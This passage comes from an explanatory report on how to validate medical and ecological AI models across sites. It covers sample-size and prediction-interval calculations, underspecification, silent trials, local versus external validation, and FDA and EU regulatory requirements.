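Few services can meet this requirement quickly. A machine that screens 6,000 women a year would take almost three years to meet it, and its software could change in that time. Testing all 36 combinations of machine model and software version in the UK audit would take about 626,000 screens. The St. Gallen data include 35 cancers from the Philips machine. With that number, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

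Measuring the false alarm rate takes much less time, because most women do not have cancer. By the same formula, estimating a specificity of 95% to within 1 percentage point requires 1,825 women without cancer, and the same machine would screen that many in about four months.

### What five sites can tell us about a sixth

Even a very precise result at each test site leaves the next site uncertain. Suppose a model's sensitivity at five hospitals is 73%, 77%, 79%, 82% and 89%. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 6 points. A 95% prediction interval for the result at a sixth hospital is

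mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where k is the number of hospitals, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is 2.78 for five hospitals. This gives 2.78 × 6 × 1.095, or about 18 points either side of the mean. The sixth hospital could plausibly have a sensitivity anywhere from 62% to 98%, although none of the first five was below 73%.

The confidence interval for the mean extends only about 7 points either side. It describes the average over many hospitals, so using it to predict how the model will perform at a particular hospital would be a mistake.

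With the same standard deviation, adding hospitals narrows the prediction interval quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Hospitals tested | Prediction interval, points either side of the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 13 |

The interval can't fall below about 12 points, no matter how many hospitals take part, because the hospitals themselves differ. To narrow it further, developers have to reduce those differences, perhaps by adjusting thresholds, or test the model at the hospital where it will be used.

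This calculation assumes that the sixth hospital comes from the same population as the first five and that sensitivities roughly follow a bell curve. Results from five university hospitals that volunteered for a study may be a poor guide to performance at a rural clinic. The bell curve also fails near 100%. With a mean of 90%, the interval would run to 108%, so statisticians usually do the calculation on the log-odds scale.

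Some of the 6-point standard deviation is also due to chance. If each hospital's test included 139 cancers, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so the true sensitivities would vary by about 5 points. The interval for the sixth hospital's true sensitivity would then be about ±16 points.

Prediction intervals for a model's performance at a new site can be wide. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. The number of deaths at a new hospital could therefore be less than a quarter of the prediction or almost twice the prediction.

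### Models with equal test scores

The results of testing a model at several sites apply only to the version tested. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domains. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere.

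Suppose signs of disease are both brighter and sharper than healthy tissue in every training image. One network learns to use brightness and another sharpness, and their test scores are identical. If a new camera produces blurred images, only the second network fails. Standard training favoured the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia data, but here nothing in the training data favours either network. Which one the developers get depends on chance, as it probably did in the ten Camelyon17 runs.

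D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. They then tested the versions on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The versions' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this suggested that chance was not the whole explanation (p = 0.007). Two versions had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

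The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. For one of the darker types, with 798 test images, accuracy varied between versions somewhat more than expected by chance (p = 0.03). The differences for the three other types they examined were consistent with chance. One p-value this low is not surprising among four comparisons, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

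The effect is easiest to see in ordinary photos, where test sets are large. Across 50 versions of one network, accuracy averaged 75.9% on standard photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on the standard photos barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

Developers can look for such differences with stress tests, which D'Amour and colleagues divide into three types:

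- A stratified test scores each subgroup separately, such as each skin type.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about an example and checks whether the output changes. Scanning the same lung cancer slides on six scanners, as in the EGFR study, allows this kind of comparison.

Stress tests can help developers choose between versions of a model with equal scores. The developers then need fresh data from another site for the final test, because the chosen version's stress-test score will be partly luck. If they later retrain the model, even on the same data, they should repeat the tests.

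### The silent trial

Past data can differ from what a model receives in daily use. In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

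The team found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right among the blocked kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Testing on separate datasets matters because a model that developers have repaired to fit one silent trial would probably do well on that trial's data.

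A silent trial should last long enough to include the cases and conditions that matter. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital in London, where a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions and the hospital calculated the model's performance each month. Six months is long enough to notice a sudden failure, but a rare condition might occur only a few times in that period.

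Testing a model at a new site also requires correct answers to compare its outputs against. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the actual conditions of patients at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. There were no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, considers this concerning.

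Hospitals can use the results of a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the software's output, to decide how to set up the software. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team ran a chest X-ray AI silently, then used the findings to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents. But a silent trial cannot show whether doctors will follow a correct alert, ignore it or trust a wrong one, so measuring that requires a trial in which they see the output.

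### External validation or repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that medicine relies too much on external validation. They say that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used, and that success on one or two such datasets is then taken as proof that the model works everywhere.

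Youssef and colleagues also doubt that every model should work everywhere. Some models use information about how a hospital operates, such as when staff order tests. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would question how it could, given the differences in patients and care. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past data, run it silently, fine-tune it if necessary and repeat the tests regularly. They see Epic's move to local training as a step in this direction.

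Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever permanently validated, and they also recommend a local test before use. But they want more external validation, at many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies. They object to journals requiring a single external test with every new model, because this encourages researchers to report whichever site gave a good result.

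The case for repeating tests is strong. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

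*From bedside to bench* notes that validation after deployment brings its own difficulties. Repeated tests become harder to interpret once doctors use the model, because treatment can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 30% risk to 100 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of the 30 expected cases. Only 15 patients become ill, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then lowers the model's risk estimates to match, doctors may stop treating patients who need treatment.

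The most practical objection to relying on local validation is that small hospitals have too few cases. A centre that screens 2,000 women a year finds about 16 cancers, so it would need almost nine years to collect 139. It may also lack the staff to label images and analyse the results. Fine-tuning adds to this work because each hospital's version is a new model, which may behave differently from the one tested elsewhere because of underspecification.

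External evidence is most valuable in these hospitals. Suppose the model from the earlier example finds 10 of the small centre's 16 cancers, a sensitivity of 62.5%. With so few cancers, the standard error is about 10 points. Results from the five other hospitals suggest a true sensitivity of 80%, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined estimate of about 76%. The local result is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough on its own to conclude that the model misses almost 40% of cancers. The combined estimate is reliable only if the centre resembles the other five.

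Small hospitals could share the work by pooling results from centres with the same machine and software, and each could still check its own flag rate. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly ties the amount of validation to where the model will be used and what harm its errors could do. A model for one hospital mainly needs tests over time at that hospital, while a product sold to hundreds needs evidence from many sites.

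### What regulators require and what developers report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of its decision for most of the AI devices it authorises. Wu, Wu and Daneshjou (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, reviewed 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. They also trained models to detect collapsed lungs and tested them at three hospitals. According to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*, the models did well on patients from the National Institutes of Health and much worse on patients from the other two hospitals.

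Tests at several sites have since become more common. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned a test at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%, while the share with a prospective test (on patients recruited for the purpose or followed forward in time) stayed near 10%. The model's labels for multi-site testing matched those of human reviewers for 86% of the devices in the 2021 review, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such a large rise is probably real. A "multi-site" test may include only two hospitals, which may also have supplied training data.

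Two other audits measured different things:

| Audit | Devices | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, up to August 2024 | 56% reported a clinical performance study, 24% stated that there was none, and 20% did not specify |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, up to December 2025 | 2.5% had a linked registered trial, and 0.2% (three devices) had a study of patient outcomes |

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that half of the 505 reported studies did not specify their design and only 12 were randomised. About 97% of the devices had used the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That pathway does not always require a clinical study.

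*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports very low figures that probably miss some evidence. The team found trials through registration numbers in FDA summaries, which would not include a trial that began after clearance, and searched for outcome studies by device and manufacturer name. They partly blame money for the shortage, since companies gain from reaching the market quickly and get little immediate return from an expensive trial at several centres.

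FDA has made it easier to update a device after clearance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the AI. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a version from August 2025. Such a plan might cover a new threshold for a mammography AI, but someone would still have to notice that an X-ray machine's software had changed.

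Guidance on performance in use is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers a device's whole life. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft calls for developers to validate performance in representative populations and monitor for drift after release. The FDA put the final version on its agenda's B-list, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is again among the priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

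Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to use training and test data that reflect the geographical and practical setting where the system is meant to work. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

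Hospital accreditation could cover models that device regulators do not check. In 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. It encourages hospitals to assess how well AI tools work for their own patients and to monitor the tools in use.

### What ecology and mapping have instead

Species classifiers and crop maps generally don't need approval before use. Their quality depends on journal reviewers, public benchmarks and users' own checks. Map-makers can use spatial validation or a probability sample, and ecologists can exclude all data from some cameras or microphones from training, but usually no regulator requires this.

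The sample-size formula for cancers also applies to bird calls. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, a team needs about 139 calls of each species from recordings chosen at random. In the New York recordings, where the average species calls in about one five-second segment in 330, that means listening to about 64 hours of sound. Calls also tend to come in clusters, so the team would need even more. Checking detections is quicker, but at Clapp and colleagues' rate of five and a half hours per species, repeating the check for 29 species at each of their 185 sites would have taken about 29,500 hours.

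Rare classes cause a similar problem when testing maps. If a crop covers 5% of a region, surveyors would have to visit about 2,780 random points to find 139 fields where it grows. They can reduce this number by visiting more points where the map shows the crop and then correcting for the unequal chances of selection. They still need some points elsewhere to find fields that the map missed.

Ecologists have an advantage over medical researchers because a single project can have dozens or hundreds of sites. A medical study with 20 hospitals would be large, but a team with 100 cameras can keep 20 out of training, label a modest number of images from each and measure how much accuracy varies between them. The result still applies only to new cameras in similar places and seasons.
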